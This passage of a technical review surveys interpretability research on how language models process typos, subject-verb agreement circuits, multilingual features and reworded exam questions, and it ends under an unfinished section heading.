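Chan and colleagues compared typos with five other kinds of corruption on 300 Wikipedia passages. They measured how much the model's generated text changed, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). They also measured the model's negative log-likelihood, which is higher when the model predicts the text less well and was 3.9 for clean passages. The table shows the results for the smallest GPT-2 at a corruption rate of 30%.

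| Corruption | Change in generated text | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.88 | 7.2 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.80 | 7.2 |
| Random tokens | 0.58 | 8.6 |
| Random words | 0.57 | 7.4 |
| Synonyms | 0.42 | 5.4 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.39 | 6.0 |

Random characters changed the generated text most, but random tokens harmed prediction most. In the model's internal representations, CKA similarity was lowest for random characters and typos, while random tokens most increased intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many independent directions the activations vary in. None of these measures alone can therefore show which corruption does the most damage inside the model.

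The rates are not equivalent either. Changing 30% of characters alters about five in six five-letter words, far more than changing 30% of words does. Typos also change the number of tokens, so CKA compares some positions that no longer correspond.

Chan and colleagues then patched clean outputs into GPT-2's 144 attention heads one at a time. Recovery tended to be higher for copying heads, which raise the probability of the tokens they attend to. The correlation between copying and recovery in negative log-likelihood was 0.74 for random tokens and 0.60 for shuffled ones. It remained clearly positive after they accounted for each head's layer and the overall strength of its output. They do not claim that copying causes the recovery. One possible explanation is that a copying head's clean output contains the missing token, so the patch supplies that token. This would not show that the head repairs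 corrupted input when the model runs without patching. Chan and colleagues did not patch typos, because the method needed the same number of tokens in the clean and corrupted versions.

Their gradient-guided attack did more harm than random tokens in the same positions. At a replacement rate of 30%, it raised GPT-2's negative log-likelihood to 11.0, compared with 8.5 for the random tokens. It also changed GPT-2's internal representations more. The choice of replacement may matter for typos too, since some misspellings leave pieces that the model can merge and others do not.

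### How far the representation returns to the clean one

Detokenisation and word recovery are good evidence that models restore correctly spelt words split into unusual pieces, but restoration seems to be only partial for typos. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) replaced letters with their keyboard neighbours in inputs to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, using only typos that kept the number of tokens the same. At the misspelt token, the activation pointed 43 to 56 degrees away from its direction for the correct spelling (a cosine similarity of 0.73 to 0.56). The angle did not shrink consistently in later layers, which suggests that the models were not steadily restoring the word.

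The first measurement in Llama was a quarter of the way through the model, so some restoration could have happened earlier. The remaining difference was still large, although it may lie mostly in directions that don't affect the answer. Within about ten tokens after the typo, the change had fallen below 15% of its size at the typo. This could mean that the later tokens received the intended word, or that they used little information from that word anyway. Comparing the effects of replacing "largest" with "largset" and with "smallest" would help to distinguish these explanations. If the typo changed the later tokens much less than the antonym did, they probably received the right meaning.

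Estimates of how often a model recovers a misspelt word also depend on how researchers read the activations. In *iLens*, Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues (2026) used sentences that end in a common misspelling and checked whether the intended word was among the ten best matches at the misspelling's last token. In Qwen3.5-9B, the average success rate across layers was 82% when they compared activations with the model's input vectors, but 1% when they used a prompt designed to make the model name the word. In Gemma 3 12B, the comparison with input vectors found the word only 0.1% of the time.

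Their own method, iLens, passes the activation through the remaining layers while blocking attention to all other tokens. It found the word 21% of the time in Gemma and 16% in Qwen. But the remaining layers might complete a word that was still unfinished at the layer being read, so a successful reading does not show exactly when the model restored it. Kaplan et al. and Yang et al. both relied on input vectors, so their recovery rates are better for comparing conditions within one model than for comparing models.

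Most of this evidence also comes from English. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Korean typos consistently lowered accuracy. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reported that robustness to unusual token boundaries varies by language.

A model that recovers the meaning of a corrupted request may still answer it badly. Zheng and colleagues gave base versions of OLMo 2 and Llama requests split into single characters. The models sometimes understood the request but replied in garbled English, such as "I aam glade tio hear". Fine-tuning on instructions and responses removed most of the problem. Zheng and colleagues propose that both kinds of model treat the unusual tokens as misspellings, but a base model continues in the same style, while a fine-tuned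 one has learned to write its response separately from the user's request.

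## How does a model keep track of grammar when a sentence is altered?

Unlike a typo, a change of grammar usually leaves the words intact but reorders them or puts others between them, so the model has to work out again which words belong together. Researchers have studied this most closely in subject-verb agreement. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb has to match "keys", although "cabinet" is nearer and would take "is". A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would choose correctly only when both nouns were singular or both plural.

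To avoid this mistake, a model must register that "keys" is plural, carry that information to the last token before the verb, and there make "are" more probable than "is". Only attention heads move information between positions, so the second step requires at least one head. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that perform these steps in Pythia-1b, which has 16 layers of 8 heads, and in ten training runs of the smaller Pythia-410m.

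The main test inputs were sentence openings of the form "The guard near the doctors". Each was paired with an opening that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, such as "The guards near the doctors". A model passed a pair only if it gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one after both openings.

### Measuring necessity and sufficiency

The measurements start from the agreement gap, which compares the probabilities of the two verb forms:

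$$G = \log\frac{p(\text{right verb})}{p(\text{wrong verb})}$$

In the final version of Pythia-1b the gap averaged 3.48, so the right verb was typically about 32 times as probable as the wrong one. Yao and colleagues measured necessity by ablating a component to its average, and sufficiency by patching in its activation from the partner sentence:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G - G_{\text{average}}}{G} \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{G - G_{\text{swapped}}}{G - G_{\text{partner}}}$$

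$G_{\text{partner}}$ is the gap when the model reads the partner sentence. It is negative because it is still scored for the original verb. A necessity of 100% means that, without the component, the model prefers neither verb. A sufficiency of 100% means that swapping the component changes the model's verb preference as much as changing the subject does.

### A circuit that moves while accuracy stays high

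After 512 of 143,000 training steps, every model preferred singular verbs regardless of the subject, and none passed 2% of the pairs. By step 2,000, less than 2% of the way through training, Pythia-1b passed 99.0% and the median run of Pythia-410m passed 96.9%. Accuracy stayed high after that, ending at 94.8% and 91.7%.

The components behind this performance kept changing during training. Yao and colleagues ranked the MLP neurons at the subject by a gradient-based estimate of their importance at several points in training. They then intervened to find how many of the top-ranked neurons it took to reach 50% on both necessity and sufficiency. The table shows this number for Pythia-1b, along with the three heads that mattered most. Each head's score is the lower of its necessity and sufficiency. Head 15.7 is head 7 in layer 15, counting from zero.

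| Training step | Subject neurons needed | Head 15.7 | Head 15.2 | Head 13.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49% | 31% | under 4% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51% | 24% | 12% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 43% | 18% | 22% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 25% | 15% | 41% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 9% | 14% | 55% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 4% | 14% | 67% |

A different head came to carry the subject's number, but the neurons at the subject stayed largely the same. Of the 21 neurons at step 18,000, 18 were still in the final set. Path patching showed that neurons that had sent information through head 15.7 gradually switched to head 13.7.

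The neuron count also fell between step 2,000 and the end of training in all ten runs of Pythia-410m, in one case from 462 to 6. One run had dropped to 35 neurons when a sudden rise in training error disrupted it, and it finished with 255. The leading head changed in six of the ten runs. Yao and colleagues don't know what drives these shifts. Earlier work by He and colleagues had shown that separate training runs can solve a task with different heads, and here a single run relied on different heads at different times.

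The final version of Pythia-1b had a far smaller circuit than the version from training step 2,000, but it made more errors. Its errors came from sentences in which the noun nearer the verb differed in number from the subject.

### Eighteen neurons and one head

For the final Pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues reduced the circuit further, to 18 neurons and head 13.7. Ten of the neurons act at the subject, in layers 1 to 12. They respond strongly to plural nouns and stay close to zero for singular nouns and words that aren't nouns. Head 13.7 carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural to the last token, where the other eight neurons influence the choice of verb. Three of these favour the right form and five work against it. Replacing all five opposing neurons' activations with their averages widened the agreement gap by 25%.

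When the researchers replaced the whole circuit with its averages, the gap fell from 3.48 to 0.76, which makes the circuit 78% necessary. When they swapped in its activations from the partner sentence, the gap fell to −2.29, so the model preferred the other verb. Changing the subject itself gives −3.48, so sufficiency is (3.48 + 2.29)/(3.48 + 3.48), or 83%. They also intervened on the same head together with every MLP neuron in the relevant layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many neurons. This gave 83% necessity and 88% sufficiency, only slightly more than the small circuit.

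The circuit describes the second and third jobs better than the first. It leaves out the MLP in the model's first layer because averaging that MLP's output at the subject made the model's predictions worse in general. Yao and colleagues suspect that this MLP works out whether the noun is plural, and that their ten neurons pass on and strengthen the result. Some of the information also travels through head 15.2 and through neurons at the preposition. Because partner sentences differ only in the subject, the experiment shows how the information that "keys" is plural reaches the verb, but not how the model keeps "cabinet" from interfering.

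In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) found a similar asymmetry between plural and singular in the much smaller Pythia-70m. They used sparse autoencoders, which split an activation into a short list of features, much as a transcoder does for an attribution graph. Removing the plural features from a plural noun made the model choose singular verbs, and adding them to a singular noun made it choose plural verbs. Intervening on the singular features worked less well. The model therefore seems to mark plurals and treat the singular as the default. Results in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B were similar.

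If a model defaults to singular, an alteration that removes information about number should cause errors mainly with plural subjects. Neither paper tested this, but misspelling the subject would be an easy way to check.

### Changing the sentence around the circuit

Yao and colleagues found their circuit using a single type of sentence, so it might have worked only on that type. They tested the same 18 neurons and attention head on altered versions of those sentences and on other types of sentence.

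| Change | Example | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | The guard near the doctors | 83% |
| Adjective before the subject | The tall guard near the doctors | 83% |
| Adjective before the second noun | The guard near the tall doctors | 86% |
| Two adjectives before the second noun | The guard near the respected senior doctors | 88% |
| Opening word | Apparently, the guard near the doctors | 81% |
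| Opening phrase | At the office, the guard near the doctors | 85% |
| Relative clause about what the subject did | The guard that liked the doctor | 89% |
| Relative clause about what someone else did | The guard that the doctor liked | 80% |
| No second noun | The guard | 78% |
| Adverb before the verb | The guard near the doctors often | 42% |

The circuit also worked on 80 sentences from Wikipedia, with 73% necessity and 82% sufficiency, although the researchers had to write the partner sentences themselves. Its sufficiency was 82% with 13 new subjects and 85% with 36 new verbs. When the researchers copied the circuit's activations from sentences with relative clauses into sentences like "The guard near the doctors", sufficiency was 95% to 97%, so the model must encode the subject's number in much the same way in both. Activations copied from the bare subject, as in "The guard", gave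 only 59%.

The adverb is the exception. The model still handled agreement well, with a gap of 3.70 when "often" came before the verb, slightly wider than without it. But swapping the circuit's activations reduced the gap only to 0.56, so the model still preferred the original verb. Other components must therefore have kept the agreement correct. Yao and colleagues suggest that their eight neurons at the last token may act only when that token ends a noun phrase, as "doctors" does but "often" does not. If so, the model would use the same route from the subject but different neurons to choose the verb. They propose searching for these neurons while keeping the earlier part of the circuit fixed.

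Solinsky and Pakhomov found another component that depends on the form of the sentence. One feature in Pythia-70m influenced the choice of a plural verb only when other words separated the verb from its subject. So a model can behave consistently across two versions of a sentence while using partly different components for each.

### Do different constructions share a mechanism?

The sentences above all test one grammatical relation, agreement, in English. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) examines two families of constructions that look different but that linguists often explain by a common principle.

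The first family consists of filler-gap dependencies, in which an earlier word fills a gap later in the sentence. "The man knows who the teacher liked" is complete because "who" is the object of "liked". If "that" replaces "who", the sentence needs an object, such as "her". The researchers tested seven such constructions, including questions, relative clauses and clefts ("It was the man that the boss scared"). The second family has eight constructions and concerns the negative polarity items "any" and "ever", which sound natural only in certain contexts, such as after a negation, in a question or after "if".

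Kumon and Yanaka patched attention heads and MLPs in three Pythia models (1 to 6.9 billion parameters) and two Gemma 3 models (1 and 12 billion). In Pythia-1b, three heads (7.5, 7.6 and 9.2) had large effects at the last token in all the filler-gap constructions. Sentences about capital cities, with a similar distance between the relevant words, gave a different pattern, so the three heads don't simply carry any information over that distance. The other models also had a few heads that worked across the constructions, generally in earlier layers than in Pythia-1b.

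Negative polarity items did not show this pattern. After "no", the information reached the last token in earlier layers than in other constructions, and the most important heads and MLPs for "if" differed from those for superlatives. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that this is because "any" depends on the meaning of the context as well as its grammar, and that meaning differs between contexts.

Yao and colleagues studied the same 1-billion-parameter model, so the two sets of results can be compared. None of the three filler-gap heads is the main agreement head, 13.7. One of them, head 7.6, ranks third for agreement with a score of 6%, if the two papers number heads in the same way. Filler-gap relations and agreement therefore seem to depend mostly on different heads.

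Kumon and Yanaka conclude that the three filler-gap heads may help the model follow the hierarchical structure of a sentence more generally. When they amplified the heads' outputs, the model generally did better on filler-gap sentences in BLiMP, a benchmark of paired acceptable and unacceptable sentences. It also improved on agreement, but only where a phrase or clause came between the subject and verb.

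### Whether the findings hold for new words and sentence patterns

Kumon and Yanaka repeated their tests on sentences with entirely different vocabulary and a different template. Activation patching gave much the same results as before. They compared patching with distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction in the activations such that swapping only the part along that direction changes the answer. DAS had much weaker effects on the new sentences, which suggests that the directions it learned were partly overfitted to the training examples. Patching avoids this risk because it involves no training.

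Yao and colleagues used DAS to find a single direction within the 256 numbers that head 13.7 outputs. Intervening on that direction alone gave about 71% necessity and sufficiency, slightly more than intervening on the whole head. But they evaluated the direction only on the original type of sentence, with the same 16 subject nouns as in training, so the claim that one direction carries the subject's grammatical number is less secure than the claim about the 18 neurons and the head, which was also supported by tests on new words and sentence types.

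The earlier evidence that filler-gap constructions share a mechanism also came from DAS. Rozner and Shain (2026), in *Perturbation*, point out that some of these constructions end in similar words, so an overlap in vocabulary could look like shared grammar. They instead fine-tuned Pythia 1.4B very briefly on one sentence with a wrong ending, such as "him" instead of the full stop after "I know who the man liked", and measured which other sentences the change affected. As controls they used sentences with almost the same words but no gap, and they tested endings that differed from the one they had trained.

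At step 512 of the model's original training, the change spread equally to sentences with and without a gap, and most strongly between constructions with similar endings. From about step 2,000, it spread increasingly to other filler-gap sentences. The model apparently relied on shared words at first and only later learned something about the construction. These results support the shared mechanism without relying on DAS, but the method doesn't show which heads or layers are involved.

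A model may learn common constructions earlier than rare ones. In Pythia-1b, Kumon and Yanaka found that patching effects for questions such as "The man knows who the teacher liked" had nearly reached their final level by step 4,000. Sentences such as "Who the dancer is listening to is..." are about 15 times rarer in a sample of English text, and their patching effects were still below their final level at step 10,000.

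### One question in three languages

Translation is an extreme kind of rewrite, because it can keep the meaning while replacing every word. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. All three graphs had a similar structure. Features for smallness and for opposites led to features for largeness, while separate features tracked the language and helped select the word in that language.

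The researchers tested this by changing each part separately:

- They replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the question.
- They replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, again from an English prompt, and the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language.
- They replaced the features for one language with those for another. The model gave the same answer in the new language.

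These are good tests because features from English worked in French and Chinese, although the first test needed the synonym features at six times their normal strength. The three languages also share only part of the route. Of the 27 features in the groups the researchers labelled multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified graphs. English was a kind of default, since the features for largeness had stronger direct connections to English words. The graphs also missed one important step, which depended on which tokens the attention heads attended to.

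Lindsey and colleagues chose this example because their method worked on it, and they report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In a broader comparison of paragraphs and their translations, they found that the same features were active across languages most often in the middle layers, while the first and last layers were much more specific to each language. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) found a similar arrangement in models they had trained on different mixtures of languages, including some without English.

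None of this shows that the languages share a mechanism for grammar. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, which covers subject-verb agreement in 29 languages and five families of open models. In each prompt, they named a verb, asked for its present tense and gave a pronoun, and the model had to supply the ending. They patched each attention head to map which heads mattered in each language, then compared the maps within each model.

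Languages whose verbs change with the subject had similar maps. These maps had less in common with those of languages such as Swedish, where "I speak" and "she speaks" use the same verb form. English fell in between, and its maps became more like those of the first group when the subject was "he" or "she", which adds an "s" to the verb. The models therefore seem to reuse heads according to the grammatical task, even within a single language. But the prompts resembled textbook exercises, and the researchers kept only those the model answered correctly, so the same heads may not handle agreement in ordinary sentences.

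### How far models rely on surface patterns

These results come from a few models and constructions. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 articles published up to July 2025 on grammar in transformers. Of the 140 articles that examined internal mechanisms, 79% reported clear evidence of grammatical knowledge, as did 85% of the 147 that used probes. These figures rely on each article's own assessment, and researchers are more likely to publish positive results.

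Most of this research could not establish what information the models use, because only 19% of it intervened on them. Agarwal and colleagues found that probe scores are a weak substitute for intervention. The coverage is also narrow, since English was the only language in 69% of the articles and 58% of the results came from BERT and its variants. These older models read the words on both sides of a position rather than only those before it.

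Models' median accuracy on BLiMP was above 85% for every type of agreement but below 75% for negative polarity items and several other phenomena that depend on both grammar and meaning. Kumon and Yanaka did not find a shared mechanism for "any" and "ever", which fits the lower scores on negative polarity items, but nobody has shown that the lack of a shared mechanism causes them.

The review also cites evidence that models rely on surface cues and on particular words. For example, models often handle agreement less well when a sentence contains rare or invented words. The syntactic shortcut in Shaib and colleagues' OLMo-2 models is another example. Graichen and colleagues conclude that it is still unclear when and how models fall back on such patterns.

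A model could have an agreement circuit and still depend on familiar words to activate it. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a feature in Pythia-70m that seemed to respond only to plural nouns for people, such as "children", so part of the model's information about number was tied to the noun's meaning. Yao and colleagues tested their circuit on new subjects, but these were also common, single-token words for people, such as "lawyer" and "nurse". A harder test would use invented nouns, as in "The blickets near the doctor". If the model predicted "are" and the ten plural neurons responded, the circuit would also work for words the model had never learned. If it predicted "are" while those neurons stayed near zero, it would be using another mechanism, perhaps one that relies on the final "s".

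## Why does one rewording change the answer when a larger change does not?

A model can follow the grammar of a reworded question and still answer it wrongly. Hu and colleagues looked for what distinguishes harmful rewrites from harmless ones in Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B. They used exam questions in six rewritten versions, which Wang and Zhao (2024) designed in *RUPBench* to mislead models without changing the right answer. The table shows how often each kind of rewrite turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

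| Rewrite | What it does | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wh-cleft | Turns "The dog chased the cat" into "What the dog chased was the cat" | 11.8% | 10.0% |
| It-cleft | Turns it into "It was the dog that chased the cat" | 9.5% | 9.8% |
| Red herring | Adds plausible but irrelevant information | 7.8% | 5.4% |
| Stress test | Adds a redundant phrase such as "and true is true" | 7.3% | 5.8% |
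| Checklist | Adds a stray web address or social media handle | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| Compound | Adds words such as "although" and "several" | 5.0% | 4.9% |

Some of these rewrites may have changed the question's meaning. Hu and colleagues later had an AI system screen all six versions of 100 questions. It accepted every checklist and stress-test version and 61 of the red herrings, but under a strict standard it rejected all the compound and cleft versions. Some of the failures on those versions may therefore be reasonable answers to a different question.

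### Margin, displacement and gain

Hu and colleagues described each rewrite with three numbers, all measured at the last token of the prompt, where the model chooses an option letter. The first is the clean decision margin $M$, the right option's lead over its nearest rival on the original question. The second is the displacement $D$, the distance between the clean and rewritten activations at some layer $a$. The third is the gain $G$, which compares the displacement at a later layer $b$ with the displacement at $a$:

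$$\delta_a = h_a^{\text{rewritten}} - h_a^{\text{clean}} \qquad D = \lVert \delta_a \rVert \qquad G = \frac{\lVert \delta_b \rVert}{\lVert \delta_a \rVert}$$

In Qwen, $a$ and $b$ were layers 52 and 54 of 64, and in Gemma, layers 38 and 45 of 60. If the displacement is 60 at the first layer and 90 at the second, the gain is 1.5. A gain below 1 means the layers in between brought the two activations closer together.

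A logistic regression combined the three numbers into a probability of failure $p$:

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_M M + \beta_D D + \beta_G G$$

The fitted weights were negative for the margin and positive for the other two predictors, so the model was most likely to fail when its margin was small and the rewrite caused a large displacement that later layers enlarged. Hu and colleagues fitted the regression on five kinds of rewrite and tested it on the sixth, using different questions. The AUC was 0.953 in Qwen, compared with 0.869 for the margin alone. In Gemma it was 0.910, compared with 0.787.

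Including the type of rewrite as an input to the regression did not improve its predictions. Rewording a question as a cleft sentence and adding a stray web address therefore seem to cause failure under similar conditions. The AUCs are probably slightly too high, because Hu and colleagues chose the layers using the same questions they used to compute the AUCs.

The margin can't explain why one version of a question fails and another succeeds, because both have the same clean original. For the 92 questions where Qwen had both outcomes, Hu and colleagues compared failed and successful versions of the same question. The failed version had the larger displacement 68% of the time and the larger gain 78% of the time.

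They also used the regression to search for harmful rewrites of 241 new questions. An AI system wrote the candidates, and the search kept those with the highest predicted risk without seeing Qwen's answers to them. Qwen failed on 20.0% of the final selection but only 2.5% of a comparison group with low predicted risk. Across all the rewrites they then tested, failures and successes differed on all three measures:

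| Average | Qwen failed | Qwen answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Clean margin | 6.1 | 10.8 |
| Displacement at layer 52 | 90 | 62 |
| Gain from layer 52 to 54 | 1.80 | 1.58 |

The gain averaged well above 1 even when Qwen answered correctly, so these two layers did not generally preserve the correct answer by restoring the clean activation. Restoration could still have happened earlier or at other tokens.

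The predictions were less reliable on ReClor, a set of logical reasoning questions. The regression fitted on the exam questions had an AUC of 0.926 for Qwen, below the 0.956 for the margin alone. It also predicted an average failure rate of 10%, when the real rate was 2.5%. Replacing the gain with the displacement at layer 54 raised the AUC to 0.978, but Hu and colleagues introduced that version after seeing the first result, and Qwen had failed on only 15 rewrites. The three numbers are therefore better at ranking rewrites by risk than at estimating how often a model will fail.

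### Why the size of the change is a poor guide

A model's internal processing can change without changing its answer. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) gives an example in which "Answer" becomes "ANSWER" in a prompt template. The model still chose the correct option, D, but many of the measured effects of word combinations in the input changed in strength or reversed.

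One explanation is that activations fall into regions where the output stays almost constant. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gradually moved activations from those of one prompt to those of another. Small changes within a region barely affected the output, while equally small changes at a boundary could alter it sharply. A large change in activations within a region can therefore affect the output less than a small change that crosses a boundary.

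Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, give an explanation based on size. If $g$ is the gradient of an answer's log probability and $\delta$ is the displacement between two prompts with the same meaning, then for small changes

$$|\Delta \log p| \;\approx\; \lVert g \rVert\, \lVert \delta \rVert\, |\cos\theta| \;\le\; \lVert g \rVert\, \lVert \delta \rVert$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between them. Liu and Chu work with the upper limit on the right. In Llama 3.2 3B, the displacement between prompts with the same meaning grew from near 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last, so the limit rose too. They conclude that the model is sensitive to wording because it pulls such prompts apart instead of grouping them together.

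But a high limit allows a large change in the answer without guaranteeing one. With a gradient of length 0.1 and a displacement of 70, the log probability could change by up to 7, or not at all if the two are perpendicular. As further evidence, Liu and Chu report that within each family of models, those with higher limits tended to be more sensitive to wording, and that forcing the displacement to zero at one layer made a model less sensitive. The second result shows that the displacement matters, but not whether the effect comes from its size or its direction, because setting it to zero removes both.

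Hu and colleagues measured how well size alone predicts failure. Halfway through Qwen, the displacement had an AUC of 0.462, slightly worse than guessing. They also tried a linear account that did include direction. Let $m_j$ be the right option's lead over wrong option $j$ on the clean question, and $g_j$ the gradient of that lead at layer 32. If later layers responded linearly, the model would fail when the predicted loss exceeded the lead over any option:

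$$R = \max_{j} \frac{-g_j^{\top}\delta}{m_j} > 1$$

This ratio had an AUC of 0.683, compared with 0.869 for the margin alone, and it almost never exceeded 1, even for rewrites that failed. Gradient estimates are less accurate for large changes, and this estimate used only the last token. Combining the margin and the displacement with the gain over the second half of the model raised the AUC to 0.907. Much of the missing information was therefore in what the later layers did.

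Whether the difference keeps growing also predicts failures only weakly. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) changed names in maths problems or rewrote numbers, such as "$5" as "5 dollars". They decoded a prediction from every layer and counted the share of layers at which the clean and altered predictions moved further apart. This share was higher for failures in all three models they tested, which had 7 to 8 billion parameters, but its AUC was only 0.56 to 0.68. The measure doesn't include the decision margin, how much the difference grows or the direction of the difference. These models had to write out a solution, so the figures are not directly comparable with those for Qwen's option letters.

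### Splitting the change by direction

Suppose that an activation has only two numbers and a rewrite displaces it by $(1, 0)$ at layer $a$. By layer $b$, the displacement could become $(0.8, 0.6)$ or $(0.8, -0.6)$. Both have length 1, so the gain is 1. Suppose also that the decision margin is 0.5 plus the displacement's second number at layer $b$. The first displacement raises the margin to 1.1, while the second lowers it to −0.1 and makes the answer wrong. The displacement's length and the gain are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to tell the harmful change from the helpful one.

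Hu and colleagues separate what the layers add into a part along the original displacement and a part across it:

$$\delta_b = (1 + q)\,\delta_a + r \qquad r \perp \delta_a$$

The number $q$ measures how much the layers stretch or shrink the original displacement, and $r$ is new movement at right angles to it. In the example, $q$ is −0.2 and $r$ is $(0, 0.6)$ or $(0, -0.6)$. Because the two parts are perpendicular, Pythagoras' theorem gives

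$$G^2 = (1 + q)^2 + \rho^2 \qquad \rho = \frac{\lVert r \rVert}{\lVert \delta_a \rVert}$$

which is $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$ in both cases. The gain depends on the length of $r$ but not on where it points.

In Qwen, the movement across the original displacement accounted for most of the difference between failed and successful rewrites. Between layers 52 and 54, $G^2$ averaged 0.44 higher for failed rewrites of a question than for successful ones, and $\rho^2$ averaged 0.38 higher. This comparison shows only a correlation, so Hu and colleagues also changed the direction of $r$.

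For each question, they took one version that Qwen had answered correctly and one that it had not. In the failed version, they replaced the direction of $r$ with the one from the successful version, adjusted to stay at right angles to the failed version's own displacement. They left the rest of the displacement unchanged, including $D$, $q$ and $G$, and patched the result into layer 54. They also made the reverse swap and, as a control, rotated $r$ by the same angle in random directions. The table shows the results for 44 questions.

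| Outcome | Direction from the other version | Random direction |
|---|---|---|
| Failed version repaired | 75% | 39% |
| Successful version broken | 34% | 1% |

Random directions repaired many failures, probably because any large rotation moves the activation away from a harmful direction. But they almost never broke a correct answer, whereas the direction from a failed version broke one in a third of cases. This difference is the clearest evidence that direction affects the answer independently of the three numbers. Results on ReClor were similar, with five of seven failures repaired, but seven questions are too few for a precise estimate.

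The effect of a change in activations depends on its size as well as its direction. Halving the whole difference between the rewritten and clean activations at layer 54 repaired 51% of 187 failures, and removing it repaired 81%. In a separate test on 72 failures, moving halfway towards the clean activation repaired 51%, while moving the same distance in a random direction repaired 3%.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found a related effect without using rewrites. They rotated early activations towards different directions in six models with up to 9 billion parameters and measured how much the activation near the end of the model changed. Small rotations had little effect in any direction. As they increased the angle, directions that represented a concept, such as gender or wealth, had a strong effect sooner than mixtures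 of two concepts did. They modelled the response as a function of

$$\sum_i w_i\, |f_i^{\top} v|^p$$

where $v$ is the change, the $f_i$ are candidate directions and the $w_i$ measure the model's sensitivity to each. When $p$ is 2 and the weights are equal, an even mixture of two perpendicular directions has the same effect as an equally large change along one of them. The fitted value was about 2.3 for concept directions and about 2 for random ones. At 2.3, an even mixture has to be about 5% larger to have the same effect. That is a small difference, but it appeared in all six models.

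A change can even bring an activation closer to the clean one without repairing the answer. In Gemma, Hu and colleagues edited the activation at layer 38 using corrections taken from other questions and other kinds of rewrite. They then reversed the part of each edit that did not point towards the clean activation. This changed neither the size of the edit nor how close layer 38 was to its clean state. By layer 45, the reversed edits had brought the activation closer to the clean one in 38 of 48 cases, but they repaired only 3 of 96 failed trials, compared with 5 for the original edits.

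### Repairing failures through one attention output

Hu and colleagues next looked for a single component in Qwen that carried the harmful change. They replaced each attention and MLP output in layers 53 and 54 at the last token with its value from the clean question. They also made the opposite replacement in the clean question to measure any damage. They scored each component by the average of the repair and the damage, relative to random changes of the same size.

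The first test used the component that performed best on one set of questions and covered 244 rewrites of other questions, whether or not Qwen had answered those correctly. The average effect was not clearly different from zero for any of the three kinds of rewrite. Replacing it brought the activation at the end of layer 54 about 10% closer to the clean one, but fixed none of the three failures among these rewrites.

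An average over all rewrites can hide an effect because some rewrites raise the right answer's margin, and restoring a component's clean value then removes that benefit. In Hu and colleagues' earlier data, the attention output of layer 54 scored 0.38 for correct answers whose margin had fallen and −0.40 for those whose margin had risen. They therefore changed their rule to choose the component that worked best on failures, and fixed the choice before testing it on 250 new questions.

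On those questions, the clean attention output of layer 54 repaired 13 of 27 failures, while random changes of the same size repaired none in 108 attempts. The average effect over all rewrites was again close to zero. The positive result is credible because the researchers chose the component beforehand, but it applies only to failures. Each kind of failure also occurred only 6 to 11 times, fewer than the 20 they had set in advance as the minimum for firm conclusions.

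### The same rewrite with the answers in a different order

If a rewrite pushed the model in a fixed harmful direction, it should cause failures regardless of the order of the answer options. To test this, Hu and colleagues rotated the four options of the new questions, so that the right answer might be A in one version and B in another. They kept only questions that Qwen had answered correctly in all four orders before the rewrite.

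Of the 538 rewrites of these questions, 32 caused a failure in at least one of the four answer orders. Twenty-eight did so in only one order, three in two, one in three, and none in all four. Whether a rewrite causes a failure therefore depends on the order of the answers, possibly because the order changes the decision margin, so the same disturbance is enough to change the answer in one order but not in another.

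The 32 rewrites produced 37 failures across the different orders. Replacing the attention output of layer 54 with its clean value for the same order repaired 16 of them. To check whether this correction only favoured the right letter, Hu and colleagues tried corrections from other questions with the same correct letter, scaled to the same size. These worked in 10 of 148 attempts, and random changes never worked. Some of the correction may therefore carry over between questions with the same correct letter, but most of its effect was specific to the question.

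A clean value from the wrong order of options could do harm. When Hu and colleagues moved the options but used the value from the original order, Qwen chose the old letter in 25% of cases, compared with 0.5% without the replacement. The replacement value was typically five times as large as the correct one, so its size may explain part of the damage. They did not test whether a correction computed for one order would work unchanged in another.

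A small margin, a large displacement and a high gain made failure more likely across all six kinds of rewrite, but the internal direction that caused the failure depended on the question and probably on the order of its answers. In Gemma, the corrections for different questions overlapped somewhat, with an average cosine similarity of 0.47 within one kind of rewrite and 0.34 between kinds. A defence that removed a single "rewording direction" would probably miss much of what causes these failures.

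### Patching an activation and changing the input

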